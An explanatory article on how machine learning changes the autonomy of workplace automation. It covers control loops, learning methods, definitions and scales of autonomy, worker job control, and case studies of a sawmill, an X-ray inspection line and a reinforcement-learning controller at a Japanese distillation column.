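# Machine learning in workplace automation: machine autonomy, independent decisions and human oversight

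## Automated systems and where machine learning fits into them

Workplace automation is the use of machines and software for tasks that people would otherwise do. An automated system is a machine or program that carries out all or part of a task without a person performing each step, such as a bottling line, a goods lift or a payroll program. For most of the twentieth century, engineers built such systems by specifying in advance what the machine should do in each situation. With machine learning, a computer instead derives the behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Manufacturers and software firms now put learned components, the parts whose behaviour comes from such training, into robots, inspection cameras, vehicles and office programs. Some of these components take over judgements that operators, inspectors and clerks used to make. In this way, machine learning affects a machine's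 autonomy, which is the extent to which someone has set it up to operate without a person's involvement.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

Almost every automated system repeats the same cycle. A sensor measures something, a controller selects a response, and an actuator (a motor, valve or heating element) carries it out. The next measurement then picks up the effect. For example, a factory might need to keep a tank of cleaning fluid at 60 °C. When a thermometer in the fluid reads 57 °C, the controller compares this with the target and switches the heater on, and a second later the thermometer takes another reading. A packing conveyor has different parts but follows the same cycle. Each box breaks a light beam across the belt, the controller counts the breaks, and after the twelfth a pusher moves the batch into a carton.

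In conventional equipment, the deciding part is a fixed rule or formula. Factories commonly run their rules on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads its inputs, works through its program and sets its outputs many times a second. A three-line program for the tank might turn the heater on below 58 °C, turn it off above 62 °C, and keep it off at any temperature if the tank is empty. Between 58 and 62 °C, the controller leaves the heater as it was, so that it doesn't switch on and off every second.

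When switching a device on and off is too crude, engineers often use proportional-integral-derivative control, which works from the error, the gap between the wanted value and the measured one. For example, the controller sets a heater's power to a weighted sum of the current error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing.

Either controller may switch or adjust the heater thousands of times in a shift without anyone approving any of these actions, so automated systems were running without a person in each step long before machine learning. But a person chose the settings of 58 and 62 degrees and the three weights. A technician can read the program, work out what it will do at 57 degrees, and treat anything else as a fault.

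The method works only if somebody can write the rule. "Below 58 degrees" is easy to write, but "the parcel looks damaged" is hard to express using the data a camera supplies. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 points is a million brightness values, and all of them shift when a cloud passes over the skylight.

### How a machine learns from data

Suppose a parcel depot wants a camera to pick out damaged parcels. It collects 20,000 photographs, and workers mark each one "damaged" or "intact". The developers set some aside for testing, say 2,000, and use the rest as training data. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions. A training program feeds in a photograph, compares the model's output with the worker's mark, and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. It does this for all the training data, usually many times over. The developers then use the photographs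 they set aside to see how the model does on parcels it wasn't trained on.

Once in use, the model receives a new image and returns an output, such as "damaged", with a confidence score, such as 0.93. The confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. If the estimates are accurate, about 93 of every 100 parcels that the model labels damaged with a score of 0.93 will be damaged. The estimates may be inaccurate, so the depot has to check them.

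Somebody still has to write an ordinary rule to turn the score into an action, such as "push the parcel off the belt if the score for damage is above 0.9", and an ordinary controller still drives the belt and the pusher. Systems that use machine learning are usually built this way, with one learned component and conventional machinery for the rest.

The parcel camera uses supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the answer the model is meant to learn. The answer can be a category, as here, or a quantity. For example, a pump maker with years of vibration recordings and failure dates can train a model to estimate how many hours a pump has left. "Supervised" refers to these answers, not to a person watching the system at work. The model can learn only what the answers contain, so if the depot's workers habitually overlooked crushed corners, it will tend to overlook them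 too.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. For the heated tank, a designer could give a high reward when the fluid is near 60 °C and subtract something for the electricity used. The system then learns by trial and error how much heat to apply at, say, 57 °C. Developers generally prefer to do this with a simulated tank, because early attempts are bad and a real tank can boil over. The designer uses judgement to set the reward instead of to write the rule. If the reward leaves out wear on the heater, the controller will not account for it.

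The name "large language model" describes what the model handles, which is text, more than how it learns. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or part of a word from everything before it. They then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, so both of the methods just described usually play a part. Because its output is text, the same model can sort complaints, draft a reply, or write a command for another program to execute. The probability it computes for each next piece of text measures how likely the wording is, which can differ a good deal from how likely the statement is to be true.

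### Four places for a learned component

A robot does not necessarily use machine learning. *Cognitive automation*, a policy brief from the European Union's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), classifies systems by whether their software is based on AI or is merely complex, and separately by whether the device physically manipulates anything. For example, a welding arm that repeats a stored path is a robot with no learned component, while a program that reads insurance claims has no moving parts but may consist largely of a learned component.

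Within the cycle, what engineers lump together as "deciding" involves several distinct jobs, and a learned component can do any of them.

*Perceiving* turns raw readings into a description, such as a person, a forklift or a torn label. Rosen, Donoghue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cognitive automation*, a longer study for the same agency, that although driving looks like physical work, the AI in self-driving vehicles mainly automates the driver's perception, and its analysis then triggers the physical response, such as braking. The braking can follow a simple written rule, but even a well-written rule won't be applied if the perceiving component misses the pedestrian.

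*Predicting* produces a statement about what has not happened yet. Examples include the pump model and the monitoring of factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists anticipating failures among AI's contributions. The federation is a trade association describing its members' market, so this is stronger evidence of what firms are selling than of how well it works. A prediction also changes nothing until a person or another part of the system acts on it, for example when a maintenance planner orders a bearing or a written rule slows the machine down.

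*Choosing an action* is closer to what people usually mean by a decision. EU-OSHA gives the example of a conversational system on a customer-support line, which either resolves the caller's problem or passes the caller to a specialised human operator. Older telephone menus made such choices by rule ("press 2 for billing"). When a learned component makes the choice, a supervisor has no list to check for which calls go where.

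*Planning a sequence* means setting out several steps in advance, where each step depends on the one before. EU-OSHA describes decision-support systems for administrative work that take in the current state of a project and suggest a course of action or the next steps. The agency expected them to matter most in construction and in organisations that process forms in bulk, such as insurers and public services. These systems only suggest steps, whereas a software agent (a program built on a language model that acts through tools such as files and e-mail) can also carry them out.

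People can remain at any point in the cycle, and not always where one would expect. Rosen and colleagues mention delivery workers who used to plan their own routes and now follow routes optimised by an algorithm. The software has taken over the planning, while the workers still do the driving. The software may not use machine learning, since ordinary route optimisation can be calculated without training data.

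### A marked track and a chosen route

An automated guided vehicle carrying pallets through a warehouse follows a track, typically a magnetic strip or a painted line on the floor. A sensor under the vehicle measures how far it has drifted from the track, and a controller uses a fixed formula to steer it back. If someone has left a crate on the track, the vehicle stops until someone removes the crate.

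An autonomous mobile robot carries a map of the hall, compares it with laser scanner readings to work out where it is, and calculates a route to its destination. If a crate blocks the route, the robot calculates another. If the direct aisle is 40 metres long and the way round is 70, the detour adds 20 seconds at 1.5 metres per second. A guided vehicle that follows a line on the floor would wait until a worker noticed the crate. The robot chooses the detour without a person making that decision for the trip. This raises new questions for the people who share the hall, because they can no longer tell from a line on the floor where the vehicle will go.

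How much a machine decides for itself is a separate matter from whether it learned to do so. A mobile robot can choose its own routes with no learned component, because finding the shortest free path across a map is a textbook calculation and a programmer can write out every step of it. A vehicle that never leaves its painted line can still use a learned component to recognise people. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, comes close to attributing a robot's choice of route to machine learning when it writes that building AI into a robot's body lets it navigate autonomously, alongside added abilities such as machine vision, speech recognition and a sense of force. This is partly right, since a learned component may well be what distinguishes a person from a pallet in the camera image.

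### How common these systems are

The best-known statistics count robots, firms or users. None of them counts learned components, and this limits what anyone can conclude from them.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the standard source for robot statistics, reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Over 600,000 were installed that year. Manufacturers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, up 24%, and the largest group was transport and logistics robots, at 117,000. Manufacturing now averages 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees worldwide, and South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066.

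These counts do not separate learned from rule-based systems. The federation uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". The definition does not specify how the program is produced. The welding arm with its stored path counts as one robot, and so does an arm that finds loose parts in a bin with a learned vision system. The definition of a service robot, which is based on performing useful tasks, does not distinguish learned from rule-based systems either. The share of the five million that involves machine learning remains unknown.

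The firmest European figures on AI use come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Its *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, including 55% of large businesses and 19% of small and medium-sized ones. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. AI use has risen recently. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, on the EU's open-data portal data.europa.eu, gives 7.7% for 2021, and EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises* gives 8.0% for 2023 and 13.5% for 2024, counting enterprises with ten or more employees.

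Eurostat's count of businesses using AI is a much closer measure of learned systems than the robot figures are, but it is not exact. Its definition, reproduced in CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023*, covers systems that use techniques such as text mining, computer vision, speech recognition or machine learning to predict, recommend or decide. Most current products of this kind are trained on data, but some techniques, such as text mining, can also run on written rules. Eurostat also counts firms, so a company where one clerk summarises letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses learned inspection on every production line. The most common uses in 2025 were analysing written language (12% of businesses), generating images, video or sound (10%) and generating language (9%), all of which are work with information and can be done without moving machinery.

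Surveys of generative AI use count machine learning systems separately from other automated systems, but they cover only one kind, tools that produce content such as text or images. Eurofound's *Don't use AI for the sake of AI* reports that around 12% of workers in Europe said in 2024 that they used such tools in their jobs. In Eurostat's figures for 2025, 16% of recent internet users had used them for professional purposes. The two surveys covered different populations, so the difference between these figures does not measure growth.

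The newest figure comes from a Eurobarometer poll summarised in dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). The poll found that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed use AI and algorithmic management, most of them in a limited and experimental way. Algorithmic management means digital systems that help managers with tasks, schedules, performance or staffing, and the poll included such systems whether or not they use AI. A scheduler with fixed rules could therefore count, which may partly explain why the figure is double Eurostat's. Most companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% reported full automation.

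## What autonomy means for a machine

Only 2% of the companies in the Eurobarometer poll reported full automation, but the true share depends on what counts as a machine running by itself. Researchers, lawmakers and engineers mostly treat autonomy as a matter of degree and connect it with how little people have to do while the machine is running. They disagree about whether autonomy is a capability of the machine or a choice made by its designers, and about whether a machine that makes no decisions can have any autonomy.

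### Able to run alone or set up to run alone

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. They adapted an older definition from robotics, the ability to work for a long time without a human operator, but treat autonomy as a design choice rather than an ability. If a developer requires the user to approve each outgoing e-mail, the agent becomes less autonomous, even though it can write e-mails just as well as before.

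*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By this definition, an approval step would not change how autonomous a machine is. The definition suits a laboratory comparing what different agents can do, but it is less useful to a shift manager, who needs to know how often somebody checks the machine now on the floor.

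*What is AI?*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also defines autonomy by what a system can do, as the degree to which it can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated the task to it. Suppose a stock-control program retrains itself every night on the day's sales but cannot place an order until a buyer approves it. It has a good deal of autonomy in learning and very little in acting. A definition limited to operation would miss the nightly retraining.

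In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (2022), Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues call a system autonomous only if it needs no input or guidance from a person. They treat anything short of that as automation, so most workplace systems would count as automated but not autonomous.

Definitions of autonomy also differ on whose involvement counts. Feng and his co-authors count the user's, and the user is whoever issues the request, which can be another program. If a purchasing agent asks an invoicing agent to pay suppliers and has to approve every payment, the invoicing agent has low autonomy on their definition, even if no employee ever sees a payment. An assessment of human oversight should therefore count the involvement of people, as the OECD does.

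### The AI Act's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act uses autonomy for a different purpose, to help define which software the law covers. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to work with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs. These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives can be explicit or implicit, and it may or may not adapt after deployment.

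In *Recital 12*, reproduced on a European Commission page, lawmakers explain "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with capabilities to operate without human intervention. Because this explanation includes both independence and capabilities, it leaves unclear whether autonomy is a design choice or a capacity.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), only systems that rely entirely on manual operation fail the autonomy condition. A program can meet the condition even if a clerk types in every input, as long as the program works out the result itself. The Commission writes that the condition does not depend on a particular technique such as machine learning, although it describes a system's capacity to infer as key to its autonomy.

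The requirement to infer excludes much more software. Recital 12 excludes systems that execute operations automatically using rules written solely by people. It includes machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, such as early medical diagnosis programs. Some systems with learned components still fall outside the definition. The European Commission's guidelines give the examples of a model that predicts network traffic to allocate satellite bandwidth about as well as established methods do, and of predictors that do no better than an average. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

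Two passages in the guidelines are hard to reconcile. In one, the Commission lists predictions as the outputs that require the least human involvement. In another, it says that a decision implies a fully automated process with no human intervention, which seems to mean that decisions require the least. The Commission may have been thinking of how a system produces a prediction in the first passage and what happens after a decision in the second. Its remark that recommendations become decisions if a company applies them automatically is more helpful. For example, a recruitment program that ranks candidates for a manager can contain the same model as one that sends out rejections automatically.

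### Three scales and one parcel sorter

Researchers have proposed many scales for measuring how much autonomy a system has, and three of the main ones describe the same machine differently.

Suppose the parcel depot installs a sorter. A camera photographs each parcel, a learned component reads the postcode, and a written rule sends the parcel down one of forty chutes. The shift supervisor can see on a screen where each parcel went and can stop the belt. If the component can't read a label, the parcel rolls to a table where a worker keys in the postcode.

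Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the classic scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form that later authors usually give, its ten levels are:

1. The person does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
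6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

For most parcels the sorter is at level 7, because the screen reports each one after it has been sorted. If the depot replaced the screen with a log that the supervisor could look up, the sorter would be at level 8. Reading labels at the table is at level 1, since the worker does it unaided, and would rise to level 3 if the screen offered three likely postcodes. If 97 parcels in 100 have readable labels, calling the sorter "a level 7 system" is accurate for all but the three that take up a worker's time.

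In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. As Niehaus and colleagues describe the method, a designer picks a level for each function and then checks how it affects the operator's mental workload, attention, awareness of the situation and skills. The designer adjusts the level if the effects are too harmful, and then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. The sorter scores high on all four functions for readable parcels. At the table, the worker takes over the analysis by reading the postcode, but the written rule still determines the chute.

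Grading by function also describes arrangements that fit none of the ten levels well, such as one where a computer decides and a person carries out the decision. If the depot replaced its mechanical pushers with a lamp over each chute, a worker would carry each parcel to the chute whose lamp lit up. The software would still take the picture, read the postcode and select the chute, and only the action would pass to the worker.

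Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user, and specify what controls each role needs:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Planning by the user; a request or approval before each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress |
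| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Watches through activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

They illustrate all five levels with one agent whose ability stays the same. At every level it has the same model and tools, and it gets the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at level 5 the agent delivers the finished report.

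The sorter's supervisor is an observer. The worker at the table is closer to an approver, because they step in only when the sorter can't proceed. But the worker did not start the run, so on a strict reading of the definition they aren't a user, and keying in postcodes would not count as involvement. The scale was made for agents that serve one requester, so it does not fit well with a production line where one person starts the machine and another deals with its failures.

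### Capability, range of action and permission

Each scale describes how a company has set up a system, not how capable the system is. The two are easy to confuse, and several recent papers try to prevent this.

Capability is what a system can do when allowed to. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and that a much weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which in practice is the range of things an agent can affect through its tools. An agent that processes figures all day without supervision, using only a calculator, has high autonomy but little agency.

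An agent's permission is what an organisation has authorised it to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for setting it, based on the review process at ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first grade the agent's technical capability from C1 to C5, which limits how much permission it can have. They then consider the possible harm, whether actions can be undone and who would be accountable, and choose a permission level from A1 to A5. At A1 a person calls the agent for each task, at A2 it only advises, at A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 people set goals and constraints in advance, and at A5 they set only policies. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should not deploy the system in that form. The team expects most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

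Scales modelled on the levels for self-driving cars combine what a system can do and what it may do in one progression, a weakness that Zheng's team identifies and the procedure corrects. But the procedure's upper limit is doubtful for plant machinery. The table of capability levels puts pattern-recognition models and isolated manufacturing systems at C1 and allows them no more than A1, where a person has to start every task. The parcel sorter's label reader is a pattern-recognition model, yet the sorter handles thousands of parcels without anyone starting each one. The paper's text, however, allows a less capable system more freedom within a tight scope, which is the better rule for narrow, well-tested machines.

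A machine's set-up can also differ from what was permitted. The depot's safety manager may have authorised the sorter to reject damaged parcels only after a worker confirms each one, while the installer left the automatic mode on. The sorter then has more autonomy than anyone permitted, and a review of the written authorisation alone would miss it.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from range of action but argue that designers can't choose them independently. Their scale for range of action goes from reasoning about supplied text, through safe local tools and read-only access to outside sources, to changes that are easy to undo and then changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct its mistakes, so the designer has to limit what it can change. An agent that scans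 new legislation and posts briefings can run almost alone because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that can update a database or send formal notices is workable if an official triggers each step.

Safin and Balta's argument for this is qualitative and doesn't rest on a measured relationship. It applies mainly to systems that make mistakes nobody can foresee. A goods lift moves heavy loads all day without an attendant because engineers can work out in advance what its controller will do. There is less reason to trust a language model to make payments unattended.

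The two 2026 papers also treat reversibility differently. Zheng's team builds it into the allowed level, so an agent at A3 must have a person's approval, be able to undo its actions or have some other safeguard. Safin and Balta treat it as a property of the action, whoever approves it. Their version is easier to apply to the sorter because workers can fetch a parcel back from the wrong chute until the lorry leaves, and a supervisor's approval doesn't change when it leaves.

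### The case against a single number

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, David Woods and Matthew Johnson published the best-known attack on levels of autonomy, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, in 2013. They reject the idea that autonomy has only one dimension. A machine's ability to look after itself can vary separately from its freedom from outside control. For example, a warehouse robot may recharge itself and steer round obstacles for a week while a dispatcher chooses every destination. They also object to using levels as a plan for development. Automation commonly changes the work people do and creates new coordination between them and the machine, but a scale with full autonomy at the top implies that engineers should aim for higher levels and that each step simply removes some human work.

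The newer scales address part of this. Feng and colleagues do not treat a higher level as better, and they tie each level to the controls a developer should build. If a company wants its staff to act as collaborators, for example, the staff need a way to take over halfway through a task as well as an off-switch. Zheng and colleagues defend a short scale because lawyers and risk managers have to use it alongside engineers, and may misapply or ignore one that is too complicated.

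Some experimental evidence also supports grading autonomy by level. According to Niehaus and colleagues, David Kaber and Mica Endsley compared arrangements on their own ten-level scale and found that people performed best at low to intermediate levels. At higher levels, people coped less well when the automation failed. This pattern suggests that the scale reflects something about how people and machines work together.

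Even so, one number does not adequately describe a whole machine's autonomy. The sorter was at level 7 for parcels on the belt and at level 1 for reading labels at the table, and an average of 4 would describe neither function. A level is informative when it refers to one function, under stated conditions, and to a particular person's role.

### Is machine learning what makes a machine autonomous?

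Four simple systems show how far the definitions agree.

| System | Learned component? | Runs without a person? | AI system under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on the cleaning tank | No | Yes, for weeks | No, since people wrote all its rules |
| Automatically fed press with a fixed cycle | No | Yes, during a production run | No, for the same reason |
| Pump model that only advises | Yes | It makes estimates alone but changes nothing | Probably, unless a simple average would do as well |
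| Camera system that pushes damaged parcels off the belt | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The thermostat has high autonomy under any definition based on how much people have to do. The AI Act's autonomy condition is harder to apply. The Commission's example of a system that meets it is one whose output no person controls manually or specifies exactly. No one controls the heater manually, but the 58 and 62 degree settings specify exactly when it switches. Either way, the thermostat is not an AI system under the Act, because it does not infer anything in the Act's sense.

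The definitions differ more on the press. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) puts a robot arm that repeats a fixed sequence at level 0, "no autonomy", because it has no sensing or decision-making and carries on even if the part is missing. A press that stamps sheets in the same way would also be at level 0, even if nobody touches it for hours. Mirsky's scale is about the ability to make decisions independently of a human teammate, while the OECD and Feng's team measure how much people take part. It is clearer to keep these separate and say that the press has high autonomy but makes no independent decisions. If a worker had to push two buttons for every stroke, the machine's autonomy would be low, and it would still make no decisions.

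The pump model and the parcel camera both rely on learned components, and either could be the more sophisticated. The difference is that the company has connected the pump model to a maintenance planner and the camera to a pusher. If the company let the pump model order bearings and shut down pumps, the model would gain autonomy without further training.

Machine learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. The thermostat and the press run on their own without it, and the pump model uses it, but a person makes the decision. Machine learning widens the range of judgements that companies can automate, and so increases the amount of work they could choose to leave unattended.

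### The worker's own autonomy

In occupational psychology, "autonomy" usually refers to the worker. It means a person's influence over their own work, such as its timing, methods and decisions, and is also called job control. European employers' organisations and trade unions had something close to this in mind when they included a "human in control" principle in their 2020 agreement on digitalisation. Niehaus and colleagues, at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, connect the principle with job control and examine what happens to it as automation increases.

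Greater machine autonomy does not always reduce workers' control over their jobs. If a robot stacks boxes without needing attention, the worker who used to stack them may gain time for more varied tasks. Niehaus and her co-authors cite a study of one organisation in which employees did not lose autonomy when digital technology took over repetitive work. Workers can also have little control when a machine has little autonomy. The sorter with lamps over its chutes cannot move a parcel without a worker, but the worker has no say in where the parcels go and very little in the pace. Counting how often a person takes part would therefore give a misleading impression of human control.

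Theories of work stress suggest why this matters. In Robert Karasek's model, the most harmful jobs combine high demands with little freedom to decide. High demands can help people develop when they have plenty of that freedom. In Peter Warr's model, too much control can also be harmful, so a moderate amount would be best, but the model does not specify how much that is.

Niehaus and colleagues analysed responses from 6,153 of the more than 8,000 employees surveyed by telephone in 2019 at about 2,000 German companies. The employees reported how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next work step. The average answer was between "rarely" and "sometimes", both for information technology and for machines and tools.

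People who received more instructions reported less control on all four measures: organising their work, setting its speed, choosing how to do a task and influencing the amount of work. The associations were small. For information technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in instructions (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary) was associated with a decrease of about 0.15 in freedom to organise work and an increase of 0.18 in repetition. For machines, the figures were about 0.06 and 0.19. Instructions from machines were also associated with slightly more physical exhaustion and feeling drained, but not with emotional exhaustion. Instructions from information technology were not linked to any of these three signs of burnout. The researchers suggest that people who work mainly with information technology may start with more control, so losing some of it harms them less.

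These results do not establish that the technology reduced anyone's control. Employers may be more likely to install instruction systems where the work is already repetitive, and one survey of people's own impressions can't distinguish between the two explanations. About one in six of the people approached took part, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in education and other characteristics. The survey also did not separate AI from other technologies, such as ordinary software and production machines, so its results describe work in which a system tells people what to do, whether that system follows written rules or uses a learned component.

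## From written rules to learned decisions

Some judgements, such as whether a parcel looks damaged, are hard to write as rules because the inputs vary too much. Training can handle this variation by fitting a function to many examples. Others are hard because the aims conflict, and the best compromise changes with the weather or the raw material. Training can handle these conflicts by scoring the results of many attempts.

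### Sorting boards in a sawmill

In a traditional sawmill, a worker stands beside the conveyor while planks pass at 1 to 1.2 metres per second. The worker has a moment to judge whether each plank is broken or too crooked and, if so, pulls it off or stops the belt. The planks weigh 20 to 30 kg on average, and some weigh 100 kg.

EU-OSHA's *Cognitive and Physical Automation in a Sawmill Production Line* describes a newly built mill in which a learned component makes this judgement. A 3D camera measures the distance to many points on the board's surface, and software classifies the resulting shape as "OK" or "Not OK". An "OK" board continues along the belt, while a "Not OK" board stops at a robot, which uses coordinates from a second vision program to pick it up and put it on a shelf for scrap. Operators supervise from a control room.

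The mill's project planners told the developers which defects to look for, and operators can adjust the tolerances. But no one looks at an individual board before the robot scraps it, unless the software is uncertain and stops the line. An independent decision is a choice among actions that no person made or approved in that case. The software makes such a decision each time it scraps or passes a board without stopping the line.

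A German factory that makes circuit breakers and switching equipment uses a learned component more narrowly. As EU-OSHA's *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing* explains, an X-ray inspection flags possible faults in soldered joints, and a model then estimates whether each flag is a false alarm. A worker tests the piece only if a fault seems likely. EU-OSHA classifies the system as assisting the worker, which is accurate for the pieces that a worker tests. For the other flagged pieces, the model's estimate is final, and a real fault that it dismisses could leave the factory.

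Neither case study gives an error rate. The sawmill also had no earlier period of manual sorting to compare with, and the company that EU-OSHA studied supplied the system. The cases are good evidence of how firms divide such work, but they don't show whether the software assesses boards or joints better than a person.

### A column with two valves

The best-documented case of a learned component balancing conflicting aims is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the synthetic rubber business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. It purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Heat at the bottom turns part of a liquid mixture into vapour, and the substances separate because they boil at different temperatures. Butadiene boils at a similar temperature to the substances mixed with it, so the column needs a steady liquid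 level and carefully adjusted heat.

Some of the heat is waste heat from other parts of the plant, which saves fuel but varies in supply. The rest comes from boiler steam, which is dependable but costs money. Using as much waste heat as possible therefore makes it harder for the operator to keep the level steady, and a sudden shower can also upset the balance by cooling the column.

The plant had already automated most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves on this column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. JSR had tried proportional-integral-derivative control, the weighted-sum method engineers use for heaters and many other devices. It had also tried advanced process control, in which a mathematical model predicts how the process will respond and sets targets for the simpler controllers.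 JSR told a plant-safety council at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) that neither method could handle the disturbances, according to the council's minutes, *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022).

### State, action, reward and policy

JSR and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, turned to reinforcement learning, which does not need a list of correct valve settings. It describes a control problem in four terms:

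- The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment, such as the liquid level, the temperatures and the supply of waste heat.
- An *action* is something the controller can do, in this case choosing settings for the two valves.
- The *reward* is a number that scores the result of an action.
- The *policy* is the rule that gives an action for every state.

A thermostat's written rule is also a policy, but in reinforcement learning a training program searches for one that earns as much reward as possible over time. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

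$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and the sum covers rewards from now on. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible chance events, such as rain or a change in the raw material. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as one now.

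Adding up future rewards matters because valve movements have delayed effects. Extra steam might correct the level within minutes and disturb it half an hour later. A policy based only on the next reading would not account for the later disturbance.

The reward also determines how much weight each of the conflicting aims gets. In an invented example, the designers start with 10 points, subtract 1 for each percentage point by which the level misses its target, and subtract 2 for each tonne of steam used per hour. One pair of valve settings keeps the level 1 percentage point off target and uses 3 tonnes, so it scores 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. Another leaves the level 3 percentage points off target but uses only 1.5 tonnes, so it scores 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If the designers double the penalty for the level, the scores become 2 and 1, and the first pair scores higher. Designers of any real reward have to settle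 the same trade-off. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning.

### From simulator to direct control

JSR and Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator to avoid trial and error on a live column full of flammable material. They had built the simulator from the plant's design data and checked it against past operation. It could simulate a month of plant operation in a day. A Yokogawa vice president writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the algorithm needed only about 30 learning trials.

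Next, the engineers gave the model two years of past data and live readings from the column, without connecting it to the valves. They wanted to see what it would have done, including when something had gone wrong, and whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training the model.

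The controller then displayed recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This exposed faults that the earlier checks had not removed. According to the METI minutes, product quality varied and the liquid level swung too much, so the engineers analysed the model's behaviour and revised it. They went ahead with the version that varied least, although it tended to run higher than the operators did.

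From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set both valves directly. It ran for 35 days without an operator taking over, and all the butadiene produced met its specification. The companies had set 30 days as the test of success, and the run ended because the plant was due to shut down for maintenance.

At the operators' rate of four rounds of adjustment an hour, the controller replaced about 3,360 rounds of manual work in those 840 hours. It may have moved the valves more or less often than they did.

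The expected labour saving was small relative to the number of rounds. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on projects that the ministry subsidised, puts it at about 70 person-days a year, roughly a third of one person's working year. If the column ran all year, operators would make about 35,000 rounds, so the saving would be just under a minute per round, assuming eight-hour days. The larger benefit for operators may be that they no longer have to return to the same two valves every 15 minutes, day and night.

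### What the operators kept

The controller could move only two valves, and only within limits that people had written as rules. The plant's alarms remained active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could switch the controller off and return to the previous arrangement.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at the plant say they had no worries because they could stop the AI. But one of them recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop it. They were nervous because the controller was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Evidently, some operators could stop the controller but weren't sure they had the authority, and they had trouble telling an unusual but sound adjustment from a mistake. The staff say that operators are now comfortable with the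 controller and have learned from some of its valve movements.

### Forty per cent less steam

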